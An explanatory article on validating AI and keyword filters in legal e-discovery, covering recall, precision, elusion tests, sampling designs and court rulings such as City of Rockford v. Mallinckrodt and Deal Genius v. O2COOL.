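# Measuring what an AI filter excludes before human review

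## What a filter hides from the people who review its output

An AI filter selects items from a large collection for people to review. Law firms use filters to find emails relevant to a lawsuit, and medical researchers use them to find studies worth reading. People usually check what the filter selects but rarely look at what it leaves out, so it can miss many relevant items without anyone noticing. Counting the missed items requires a separate measurement. The methods for this are most developed in electronic discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its own digital files and hands over what the other side has requested.

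Suppose a company facing a lawsuit holds a million emails and other documents. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) reports that reviewers averaged 20 documents an hour in the 2007 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme that tests search methods. At that pace, the company's lawyers would need 50,000 hours to read everything. They therefore run a model that selects 40,000 documents, which they can read in 2,000 hours, and nobody reads the other 960,000.

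### The two-by-two table

The million documents are the collection. The model passes on 40,000 of them, called the surfaced set. The other 960,000 are the discard set, which lawyers also call the null set. Each document is also either relevant, meaning the search should find it, or not relevant. Lawyers often say "responsive" instead of "relevant", because the document responds to the other side's request. Together, these two distinctions give four cells. The figures here are invented, and in a real case nobody would know the second row.

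| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Discarded | 48,000 | 912,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Richness, or prevalence | The share of the collection that is relevant | 80,000 / 1,000,000 = 8% |
| Precision | The share of the surfaced set that is relevant | 32,000 / 40,000 = 80% |
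| Recall | The share of all relevant documents that the filter surfaced | 32,000 / 80,000 = 40% |
| Elusion | The share of the discard set that is relevant | 48,000 / 960,000 = 5% |

The lawyers learn the first row of the table by reading the surfaced set, and they can work out precision from it. They can't work out recall, because it also depends on how many relevant documents the model discarded. The actual number is 48,000, but from the first row alone it could be anything from zero to 960,000, which puts recall anywhere between 100% and about 3%. Recall would be 80% with 8,000 relevant documents in the discard set and 20% with 128,000. In each case the lawyers would read the same 40,000 documents and find the same 80% precision.

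More careful reading does not help. A second lawyer who rereads all 40,000 documents may move a few from "relevant" to "not relevant" or back, but still won't know what is in the discard set. (Studies of medical tests have the same problem when doctors follow up only the patients whom the test flagged.) Readers sometimes find signs of a missing document, such as a reply to an email that is not in the set, and Oard and Webber mention software that looks for such gaps in email threads. A sign like this can reveal one missing document but not how many others there are, and many missing documents will leave no trace.

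To estimate recall, someone has to read documents that the filter discarded, in practice a random sample of them. The share of discarded documents that are relevant, called elusion, is easy to misread. In the example, recall is only 40% even though elusion is 5%. Oard and Webber warn that when relevant documents are rare, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion.

### A test of lawyers' own estimates

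The classic evidence that experienced lawyers lack a good sense of how much they have found comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words, on just under 40,000 documents (roughly 350,000 pages) from a company's defence in a large lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, later identified the suit as a $237 million dispute over the building of San Francisco's BART transit system. He also noted IBM's claim that its internal studies had shown recall of 80–90%.

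Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results and asked for changes until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. The researchers then drew random samples of unretrieved documents from parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant ones, and gave them to the lawyers without saying what the samples were.

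For the 40 requests on which Blair and Maron calculated results, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The recall figure is an upper estimate, because any relevant documents outside the sampled parts were not counted. The suit had just settled by then, partly because, according to Blair, the defence had convinced the city that it had the better command of its documents.

Blair and Maron noted that people who used STAIRS saw only the documents it retrieved, most of which were relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, go further, concluding from the study that people often take high precision as a sign of high recall. That is plausible, but the original test of the idea was inconclusive. Precision was somewhat higher for the requests that satisfied the lawyers at the first attempt (85.4%, against 79% overall), but the difference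 was not statistically significant. Having the lawyers search for themselves did not clearly improve recall. They averaged 15.2% on five requests, against 10.7% for the paralegals, and with so few requests the difference could easily be chance.

This evidence comes from one collection and one program and is now four decades old, but the overconfidence has turned up elsewhere. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly in which most participants believed they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, while average recall was 7%.

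### Why discovery needs a measurement

The BART defendant searched for its own benefit and would itself suffer from whatever it missed. In discovery, a party searches its own files for documents to give an opponent. Those documents may well damage its case, so it has an obvious motive not to search thoroughly. The requesting party writes its request without seeing the files and receives only what the search turned up, so it cannot see what the other side left out. US courts can penalise a party for handing over too little or for burying the relevant documents under a mass of irrelevant ones.

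The law does not require the producing party to find everything. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each response to a discovery request, certifying that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome (quoted in Schieneman and Gricks, 2013, *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*).

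Most courts apply the rule's words "complete and correct" only to the initial disclosures that each side must make in a lawsuit. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first case in which a US court expressly approved machine learning for document review, the plaintiffs argued that the defendant's lawyers had to certify that their production was complete. The judge replied that no lawyer could honestly do that with over three million emails, whatever the search method.

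The court decides whether an inquiry was reasonable by considering all the circumstances, and it must sanction a lawyer who certifies improperly without substantial justification. Both sides therefore have a use for numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe the usual dispute, in which the requesting party says the production is incomplete and the producing party answers that its process was sound and that it is best placed to choose its own methods. They add that when lawyers read every document, both sides understood the process and rarely questioned it. Validation became more pressing with the use of software whose workings neither side can see.

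Schieneman and Gricks write that lawyers have always known some relevant documents would go unproduced, but a statistical process lets them estimate how many. Rule 26(g) does not specify how many is too many, and Ahmadia and colleagues find that federal courts have said too little about successful discovery to provide a general standard.

### The kinds of filter

Keyword search is the oldest filter in common use. Lawyers choose words, often joined by AND, OR and NOT, and the software drops every document that does not match. As Blair and Maron explained, the searcher has to foresee the exact words that will appear in relevant documents but not in others. Results at TREC were mostly poor. Grossman and Cormack report that average recall for search terms was 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008.

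Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaces the word list with a model that learns from lawyers' decisions. In its first form, TAR 1.0, lawyers label a set of training documents as relevant or not, and the model learns which patterns of language go with which label. They also label a separate random sample, the control set, and withhold those labels from the model to test its predictions. They label more training documents until the predictions are good enough, then use the model to score the whole collection and choose a cut-off. Usually they read everything above the cut-off. When money is tight, or in some merger investigations, they may hand those documents over unread, and then even precision is unknown unless somebody checks a sample.

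Active learning, or TAR 2.0, has no separate training stage. The model ranks the collection, lawyers read some of the documents at the top, and their decisions retrain the model and change which documents come next. Some set-ups instead show lawyers the documents the model is least certain about, which can train it faster. The lawyers stop when the top of the queue yields very few relevant documents. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, calls TAR 2.0 probably the most widely used analytic technology for review. Ahmadia and colleagues point out its particular danger, which is that the model may score a type of relevant document low from beginning to end. Lawyers then never see those documents and can't correct the scores, so the better tools mix some random documents into the queue.

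The newest filters use a large language model. Lawyers write a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and the model labels each document. The first commercial versions kept the TAR 1.0 routine, including the control set, but lawyers revise the prompt instead of adding training documents. The model can also give a reason for each label and quote the passage it relied on, which helps reviewers check the surfaced set. It could do the same for the 960,000 discarded documents, but the reasons are of little use if nobody reads them, and Ahmadia and colleagues caution that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells such software, and they too recommend checking the labels against a random sample.

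### Ordering the queue and removing documents

A model that scores documents does not necessarily hide any of them. If the lawyers use the scores only to decide what to read first, and then read all one million documents, they will see all 80,000 relevant ones. If they stop after 40,000, the ranking becomes a filter, and the other 960,000 go unread just as if the software had rejected them. Those documents still have scores, however, so if a sample later shows that recall was too low, the lawyers can lower the cut-off and read more.

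Documents that drop out before the model runs are harder to get back. Grossman and Cormack report that many lawyers apply keywords first, because of the cost of loading documents into the review software or because a search is the only practical way to get files out of cloud storage. The model never scores documents that don't match. Even before the keyword search, documents are usually selected by employee, date range and file type. Oard and Webber note that recall calculations typically cover only the documents left after this selection, although an employee whom nobody connected with the case may have been copied into a relevant email.

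A recall figure therefore means little without knowing which collection it refers to. Suppose that the million documents in the example were what remained after a keyword search, and that this search had let through 80% of the relevant documents. The original collection would then have contained 100,000 relevant documents, and the search would have removed 20,000 of them before the model started. The table would be unchanged and would still give a recall of 40%, but recall over both steps would be 32%. Any relevant documents that the lawyers then misjudged would lower it further. Grossman and Cormack call the figure for the whole process end-to-end recall. They calculate that if the keywords, the TAR model and the human reviewers each achieve 70% recall, the whole process finds about 34% of the relevant documents.

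## Sampling the discarded items: the elusion test

Reading all 960,000 discarded documents in the example would defeat the purpose of the filter, so the elusion test uses a random sample. Reading 1,500 documents would take about 75 hours at the TREC pace of 20 an hour. If 75 of them are relevant, the elusion rate in the sample is 5%, and the lawyers can estimate that about 5% of the whole discard set, or 48,000 documents, is relevant too. Lawyers and judges often misread this result.

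### Running the test

The lawyers first fix the discard set by choosing a cut-off, stopping the model from learning further, and identifying every document that would go unread if the review ended that day. Otherwise documents could move in and out of the set while people were marking the sample, and nobody would know which set the result applied to. Some software does much of this automatically. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* explains that starting a test in the company's active learning tool closes the other review queues and suspends updates to the model.

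The lawyers also have to decide what counts as discarded. Relativity includes only documents below the cut-off that nobody has marked as relevant or irrelevant. Courts often use a wider definition that includes documents a reviewer read and rejected, so the sample can also reveal reviewers' mistakes. Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling documents excluded for any reason, including those that a keyword search removed before the model ran.

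The lawyers then draw a random sample, in which every document in the discard set has the same chance of selection. If they picked the highest-scoring discards, or a few that looked suspicious, they might find more relevant documents, but they could not apply the resulting rate to the rest of the set.

Next, a reviewer marks each sampled document as relevant or not. Ideally, the reviewer doesn't know that the model rejected the document, because knowing may influence the decision. A reviewer who sees only discards can easily guess, so Grossman and Cormack mix them with documents from the surfaced set. The reviewer needs to mark every document. Relativity's software counts a skipped document as relevant, so skipping difficult ones raises the elusion rate.

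Two short calculations follow:

elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ all documents in the sample

estimated missed documents = elusion rate × all documents in the discard set

The lawyers should also look at the relevant documents they missed. Roitblat (2020) points out that several documents may discuss the same topic, so a search that misses some documents may still have found every topic. Similarly, the lawyer Ralph Losey writes in e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) that the relevant documents in his elusion samples are usually of a kind he has already seen many times, and that he worries only about new kinds.

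Grossman and Cormack agree that most relevant documents, perhaps 70% or more, are similar to one another and may be only marginally important. But they consider a review deficient if it systematically leaves out the few that are different and important, whatever its recall. Finding two or three relevant documents in a random sample can't rule that out. They therefore suggest also searching the discard set with keywords aimed at the kinds of document the filter might have missed. These results don't count towards the elusion rate, but they can expose a gap that a random sample would probably miss.

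If the lawyers are unhappy with the result, they go back to reviewing. They may lower the cut-off or concentrate on the type of document the filter missed. Ahmadia and colleagues advise them to repeat the validation afterwards to check whether the extra work solved the problem. In Relativity's tool, the marked sample becomes training material once the review resumes, so the second validation needs a fresh sample.

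### Why low elusion does not mean high recall

Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of 1,000,000 documents with 10% richness, so 100,000 are relevant. The model surfaces 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. Elusion is 5%, so the discard set contains 45,000 relevant documents. The model found the other 55,000, and recall is 55%. A lawyer who subtracted the elusion rate from 100% would report recall of 95%.

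The mistake comes from mixing up two denominators, the discard set for elusion and the relevant documents for recall. One formula connects the two measures:

recall = 1 − elusion × (documents in the discard set ÷ relevant documents in the collection)

In the example, recall is 1 − 0.05 × (900,000 ÷ 100,000), or 0.55. When a filter discards nearly everything, the share of relevant documents it misses is roughly the elusion rate divided by richness. If relevant documents are rarer, recall can therefore be similar even with much lower elusion. In another example from the same article, 2% of the collection is relevant and elusion is 0.67%, but the review still misses about a third of the relevant documents.

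It therefore makes sense to compare an elusion rate with the richness of the collection. A filter that discarded documents at random would, on average, leave a discard set as rich as the collection, and so would a filter that rejected everything.

In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, Lilith Bat-Leah, who works on e-discovery software, compares two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In each review, the lawyers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 383 unread ones, so elusion is about 1.3%, which suggests 1,300 missed documents. Recall differs because one review had already found far more relevant documents than the other. The review that had found 30,000 has a recall of about 96%, while the one that had found 4,000 has a recall of about 75%, with a wide margin of error.

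The elusion estimate needs checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample on its own can lead lawyers to overestimate recall.

### City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt

The test works for any filter that leaves a discard set, including a list of keywords. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, two plaintiffs sued a drug company over the price of the drug Acthar. The parties agreed to search for documents with keywords and agreed on how to negotiate the search terms, but not on what should happen after the documents were handed over.

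Mallinckrodt proposed that the parties discuss further search terms if the requesting side reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. But that side might not be able to tell what was missing without access to the discard set. The plaintiffs wanted the producing party to read a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword, with a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%.

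Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample in *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018). Such samples were already part of TAR, and Mallinckrodt had given no reason why they would not work for keywords. He concluded that the sample was reasonable under Rule 26(g). Mallinckrodt had complained about the cost but offered no evidence of it, and Johnston thought the burden was modest for a case in which so much money was at stake and one side held most of the information.

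Johnston did not set a maximum elusion rate. The producing party had to hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the parties would then discuss whether to do more. If they could not agree, the court would weigh the cost of further searching against its likely benefit, and might consider making the requesting party pay part of that cost. Losey, in the e-Discovery Team article, called this the first decision to hold that lawyers should use a quality-control procedure to meet Rule 26(g). He thought the decision was right for this case but did not want courts to require the test routinely.

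Johnston wrote that sampling would turn a "known unknown" into a "known known", which is too strong because a sample gives only an estimate. He also quoted a 2012 article by Christina Zachariason to show that lawyers already sampled after keyword searches. In the case she described, less than 5% of the discard sample was potentially relevant, and she thought this was certainly a reasonable result. The example from Ahmadia and colleagues disproves her reasoning, because elusion of 5% there meant that the filter had missed 45% of the relevant documents.

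The margin of error in the order is also easy to misread. Statistical calculators turn "95% confidence, plus or minus 2%" into a sample of about 2,400 documents, and e-discovery lawyers now use that number out of habit. Grossman and Cormack object that the 2% refers to the whole set being sampled. In a discard set of a million documents, that is plus or minus 20,000, which is of little use if only a few hundred documents were missed. The lawyers can calculate the real margin only after they mark the sample.

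### Deal Genius v. O2COOL

In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case in the same federal district, such a sample contained almost nothing relevant. The court had appointed Philip Favro as special master, an outside specialist who handles part of a case for the judge, because the parties kept fighting over emails. Under a January 2023 order, Deal Genius repeated several keyword searches and produced 54 documents. It then had to test what the searches had excluded.

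Favro's July 2023 *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* records that Deal Genius reported a null set of 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found 2 that were relevant. That is an elusion rate of 0.083%, or about 490 missed documents when applied to the whole null set.

Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, this estimate is very rough. An exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%, or roughly 60 to 1,780 missed documents. One more or one fewer relevant document in the sample would have changed the estimate by about 250 documents.

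Favro himself arrived at 530 by rounding the rate to 0.08% and multiplying it by a null set of 662,502, a later figure from Deal Genius. The company had originally given 590,800 and then 590,706, and never explained the changes. Fixing the null set before the test is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

Recall can't be calculated from these figures because the order doesn't give the total number of relevant documents found. If Deal Genius had found only the 54 documents, 490 missed documents would put recall at about 10%. But Favro also mentions well over 2,000 documents that Deal Genius produced late because its earlier searches had been incomplete. If it had found 2,000 relevant documents, recall would be about 80%.

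After the test, O2COOL asked for another search of the null set, this time for documents containing a word beginning with "neck", the word "fan" and either of two surnames. The search returned 28 documents, and Deal Genius judged all of them relevant. O2COOL then asked for the same search without "neck", which returned 18 more, or 50 counting the emails and attachments that belonged with them. Deal Genius refused to read these, arguing that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline, that the search had nothing to do with the two documents in the sample, and that O2COOL could have asked for the material earlier.

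Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the documents and produce the relevant ones. Reading 50 documents was hardly a burden, and they might support O2COOL's claim that the infringement was wilful. Deal Genius had given up the deadline by agreeing to the earlier search, and the January order did not require a link to the two sampled documents. Favro also doubted the elusion test, because the sample had contained none of the 28 documents. He blamed the large number of irrelevant emails in the null set, many of them apparently from outside the period in dispute, and wrote that the 0.08% rate might be "misleading".

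The decision was sensible, but this last argument is weak. The sample included about one document in 246, so even a properly drawn random sample would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. The 28 further documents are also consistent with an estimate of 490. The irrelevant emails do lower the elusion rate, but they don't bias the estimated number of missed documents. If half the null set were irrelevant emails from the wrong period, removing them would on average double the elusion rate and leave the estimate the same. It would also make the estimate more precise, because a sample of the same size would probably contain more relevant documents.

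The elusion rate was misleading only if taken as a sign that little remained to be found. At that rate, Deal Genius would have had to read about 33,500 random documents to find 28 relevant ones, whereas O2COOL's search found them immediately. Elsewhere in the order, Favro similarly suggests that parties with a large null set and low richness consider more search terms even if elusion is low.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

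Lawyers may well read the whole sample and find no relevant documents. The estimated elusion rate is then zero, which is almost certainly too low. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the rule of three, which gives an upper limit. If a random sample of n documents contains nothing relevant, one can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is no higher than about 3/n.

The rule comes from the chance that n randomly chosen documents are all irrelevant, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of the discard set is relevant. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If elusion were any higher, the chance of finding no relevant documents in the sample would be below 5%.

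| Documents read, none relevant | Upper limit on elusion | Possible missed documents in a discard set of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Finding no relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 still allows for 2,000 missed documents in a discard set of a million. How much that affects recall depends on how many relevant documents the filter found. If it found 20,000, recall is at least about 91%, but if it found 500, recall could be as low as 20%.

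For a sample of 1,600 that contains no relevant documents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%. Their limit is higher, about 3.7/n, because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at the top. Lawyers should say which version they are using, although the difference rarely changes the conclusion.

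A sample is also likely to contain no relevant documents when they are very rare. If the million discarded documents include 100 relevant ones, a sample of 1,500 will miss all of them about 86% of the time. Those 100 may be trivial or important enough to decide the case.

### Using the test as a pass-or-fail check

Many lawyers don't need a precise estimate and only want to know whether they can stop. In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), Herbert Roitblat describes elusion as an "accept-on-zero" test. The lawyers set in advance the highest elusion rate they will tolerate, perhaps as a proportion of richness, and calculate the sample size from that. If no document in the sample is relevant, the review passes.

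The tolerated elusion rate should depend on the case. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark that parties might agree on, but in a discard set the size of Deal Genius's, it would allow more than 11,000 missed documents. Bat-Leah's ACEDS article derives the rate from a recall target instead. If a review has found 4,000 relevant documents, 100,000 remain unread, and the lawyers want recall of at least 75%, they can miss at most 1,333 documents, or 1.33% of the discard set.

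By the rule of three, an accept-on-zero test for 1.33% needs only about 225 documents, but it fails many good reviews. If true elusion were 0.65%, recall would be about 86%, well above the target, yet a sample of 225 would contain at least one relevant document and fail about 77% of the time. Bat-Leah uses a sample of 1,078 and allows up to 7 relevant documents. The same review would then fail about 40% of the time, but the lawyers would have to read almost five times as many documents.

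In the e-Discovery Team article, Losey applies zero tolerance only to highly relevant documents. If the sample contains even one, he concludes that the review stopped too early, but he accepts some ordinary relevant documents of a familiar kind. Failing a review on one document makes sense, because a single important document in a small random sample suggests that there are others. Passing is much weaker evidence, because if Deal Genius's null set had contained ten highly relevant documents, its sample would have missed all ten about 96% of the time. Losey acknowledges that random samples are of limited use when relevant documents are rare, and he treats them as one part of quality control.

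Despite these limits, the elusion test takes relatively little review time. A sample of 2,400 documents takes about 120 hours at the TREC pace, compared with almost 30,000 hours for the whole Deal Genius null set. Reviewers spend all of those 120 hours on documents that nobody would otherwise have read. The sample size is easier to choose than for a direct estimate of recall, where only the relevant documents in the sample count. Bat-Leah reckons that a control set in her example would need around 5,000 documents, although it would also give a tighter estimate. With an elusion test, lawyers don't have to hold back a control set, so they can train the model on nearly all the documents they have already reviewed.

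The test is best at detecting large failures. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of the discard set is relevant. A sample of 100 documents, which the lawyers could review in five hours, would contain five relevant ones on average, and the chance of finding none is about 0.6%.

Relativity recommends that users who are unsure which test to choose sample the whole collection, which gives richness, precision and recall as well as elusion. Near the end of a review, this takes about the same effort as sampling only the discarded documents, because people have already marked most of the high-ranking documents in the sample and the software reuses their decisions.

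## Estimating recall and its margin of error

A random sample of the whole collection is the most direct way to estimate recall, but it can require a lot of reading. Lawyers can read less by sampling only the discard set, or by sampling several groups of documents separately. The three designs rely on different assumptions. When relevant documents are rare, all of them leave a wide margin of error unless the sample is very large.

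### Sampling the whole collection

The lawyers draw documents at random from the whole collection, and a marker decides which ones are relevant. The lawyers then look up how many of the relevant ones the process had found:

recall = a ÷ (a + b)

Here, a is the number of relevant documents in the sample that the process found, and b is the number that it missed. A sample of 2,400 from the million documents in the earlier example would contain about 192 relevant ones. The model would have found about 77 of them and discarded the other 115, so the estimated recall would be 40%.

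This design needs few assumptions. The sample has to be random and include documents that arrive late, and the marker has to be right. The lawyers also have to keep the sample out of the model's training because, as Ahmadia and colleagues warn, testing a model on documents it has trained on makes it look better than it is.

The drawback is the cost. The 2,208 irrelevant documents in the sample take time to read but don't enter the formula. The estimate rests on the 192 relevant ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%. (If the lawyers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The margin of error is half the width of the interval, here 7 points.)

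E-discovery lawyers often assume that 385 documents are enough for a margin of 5 points. The number comes from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.16, rounded up to 385

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.05 is the margin of error. The two 0.5s assume a recall of 50%, which gives the widest interval. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that when lawyers use this formula for recall, n counts only the relevant documents in the sample. The number of documents they must read is n divided by richness. At 2% richness, that is 385 ÷ 0.02, or 19,250 documents, which would take about 960 hours at the TREC pace.

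| Richness | Documents to read for ±10 points (97 relevant) | Documents to read for ±5 points (385 relevant) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 3,850 |
| 2% | 4,850 | 19,250 |
| 1% | 9,700 | 38,500 |
| 0.1% | 97,000 | 385,000 |

If the lawyers read only 385 documents at 2% richness, they can expect about eight relevant ones. If the process had found six of those eight, the estimated recall would be 75%, but the exact 95% interval would run from 35% to 97%.

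The figure of 385 is a worst case. If recall is really 80%, about 246 relevant documents give the same margin, but the lawyers don't know the recall when they plan the sample. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), rounds the number to 400 and calculates that this design requires reviewing 400 ÷ richness documents.

### Combining the number found with an elusion sample

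By the end of a review, the lawyers have usually read the surfaced set and know how many documents they marked as relevant. They can then estimate only the missing part, using an elusion sample:

recall = F ÷ (F + e × D)

F is the number of relevant documents found, e is the elusion rate in the sample, and D is the number of documents in the discard set.

If richness is 2% and recall is 75%, a margin of error of 5 points requires sampling about 14,400 documents from the whole collection or roughly 11,000 from the discard set. The reduction is modest because the lawyers still have to find enough missed documents to reach that margin, and these are rarer in the discard set than relevant documents are in the collection.

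The formula also treats F as exact. If the reviewers marked irrelevant documents as relevant, F is too high. Relevant documents that they wrongly rejected are missing from the calculation if the discard set includes only unread documents.

An ACEDS article describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion sample from an active-learning review contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, put recall at 64%. Redgrave blamed the gap on contract reviewers who had rejected relevant documents. By the rule of three, the elusion sample would not have justified reporting 100% recall even if the reviewers had made no mistakes.

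Lawyers can avoid F by taking the total number of relevant documents from an earlier estimate of richness. Ahmadia and colleagues do this in an example with 500,000 documents. An early random sample put richness at about 2%, or 10,000 relevant documents. The review then marked 8,500 as responsive and left 491,500 in the discard set. A sample of 1,500 discards contained 10 relevant documents, so elusion was 0.67%, with a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 1.2%. At that rate, the review missed about 3,290 relevant documents, with a range of 1,720 to 5,900. Subtracting these numbers from 10,000 and dividing by 10,000 gives a recall of 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%.

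Even this wide interval understates the lawyers' uncertainty, because it treats the estimated total of 10,000 relevant documents as exact. The article doesn't give the size of the early sample. If it was also 1,500 documents and contained 30 relevant ones, the total could be anywhere from about 6,800 to 14,200. With 3,290 missed documents, recall would be 52% at the lower total and 77% at the higher one.

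The first formula in this subsection gives a different estimate of recall from the same elusion sample. Dividing the number found by the number found plus the number missed gives 8,500 ÷ (8,500 + 3,290), or about 72%, with an interval of 59% to 83%. But this assumes that all 8,500 documents are relevant. If there are 10,000 relevant documents and the review missed 3,290, only 6,710 of the 8,500 can be relevant, a precision of 79%. The lawyers can't tell from these figures which assumption is closer to the truth, but they can find out by sampling the 8,500 as well.

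### Sampling each group separately

Suppose they read 300 of the 8,500 documents marked responsive, which would take about 15 hours, and find that 237 are relevant. That means the filter found about 6,715 relevant documents and its recall is 67%, with an interval of roughly 53% to 80%. The interval is not much narrower, but it no longer depends on a guess about richness or on the reviewers' accuracy.

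This is a stratified sample. The lawyers divide the collection into groups, draw a random sample from each, and multiply the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group. With three groups, the formula is:

recall = N₁p₁ ÷ (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃)

- N₁ is the number of documents that reviewers marked as relevant, and p₁ is the share of the sample from this group that the marker considers relevant.
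- N₂ is the number that reviewers read and rejected, and p₂ is the relevant share of that sample.
- N₃ is the number that nobody read, and p₃ is the relevant share of that sample.

The ACEDS article works through a hypothetical review of five million documents, using the sample sizes that a court ordered in the *Broiler Chicken* case.

| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
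| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Recall is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. If the lawyers had sampled only the unread documents, they would have calculated 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. The example is extreme, because the reviewers wrongly rejected more relevant documents than they found.

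Stratifying also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% interval in this example is about 35% to 40%. A simple random sample of 3,000 documents from the same collection would contain about 363 relevant ones and have a margin of about 5 points either way, roughly twice as wide. But stratifying requires more complicated arithmetic and, as with an elusion sample, mixing the documents together before anyone reads them. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most cases and would stratify only when the groups are likely to differ in ways that matter.

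The gain depends on how the lawyers divide the sample between the groups. Oard and Webber consider a search that surfaces 5,000 of 500,000 documents, finding 2,500 relevant ones and missing another 2,500. If lawyers use a simple random sample of 2,400 documents to estimate the total number of relevant documents, 95% of their estimates will fall between 3,172 and 7,190. If they take 10% of the sample from the surfaced set and 90% from the rest, the range shrinks to between 3,583 and 6,622. With that split, they could match the precision of the simple random sample by reading about 1,360 documents. Taking half the sample from the surfaced set removes most of this advantage, because it leaves too few documents to be sampled from the rest.

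### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

When a model has scored the discard set, the lawyers can use the scores to plan the sample. Relevant documents that the model missed are usually more common just below the cut-off than at the bottom of the ranking, so it makes sense to read more there. They then have to correct for the uneven sampling by giving each relevant document a weight:

estimated missed documents = the sum of 1 ÷ π over the relevant documents in the sample

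For each document, π is the chance of being sampled. A sampled document with a π of 1 in 100 represents 100 documents.

Suppose the lawyers divide the 960,000 discards in the running example into 120,000 near the cut-off and 840,000 further down, and read 1,200 from each group. A document's chance of being read is 1 in 100 in the first group and 1 in 700 in the second. They find 375 relevant documents in the first sample and 15 in the second, so they estimate that the filter missed 375 × 100 + 15 × 700, or 48,000, relevant documents. The margin of error is about 6,100, compared with 8,400 for a simple random sample of 2,400 discards. Without the weights, the lawyers would calculate an elusion rate of 390 ÷ 2,400 and estimate 156,000 missed documents, more than three times the weighted estimate.

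Every document needs some chance of selection. If the lawyers skip the bottom of the ranking because the scores there are low, they are relying on the model they are testing, and they are likely to miss any unfamiliar type of document that it never learned to recognise. A very small chance is also a problem, because a single relevant document with a weight of 5,000 can greatly change the estimate.

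With two groups, this is a stratified sample. The same weights work if every document has its own chance of selection. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) used this design to compare search methods in the TREC 2016 Total Recall Track. Oard and Webber doubt that lawyers will adopt it, because the margin of error is hard to calculate and even harder to explain in court.

### Building an interval for a ratio

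When the numbers of found and missed relevant documents both come from samples, recall is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines how to calculate a margin of error for it. The paper starts with an example in which a search surfaces 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves 100,000 unread, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. The lawyers sample 100 documents from each set.

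On average, the discard sample contains three relevant documents, each representing 1,000. If the surfaced sample correctly estimates that 1,000 relevant documents were found, the estimated recall is 25%. It would be 20% with four relevant documents in the discard sample, 33% with two, and 100% with none, which happens in about 5% of samples. Overestimates are therefore larger than underestimates, and Webber calculates that the estimate averages 31%, above the true 25%. This bias becomes negligible in large samples with plenty of relevant documents.

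The usual "plus or minus" interval fits these estimates badly because it is symmetrical. If the discard sample contains nothing relevant, the usual formula gives a recall of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Webber recalculated the results of a team in the 2009 TREC Legal Track whose estimated recall was 78%. The symmetrical interval ran from 49% to 107%, although recall cannot exceed 100%.

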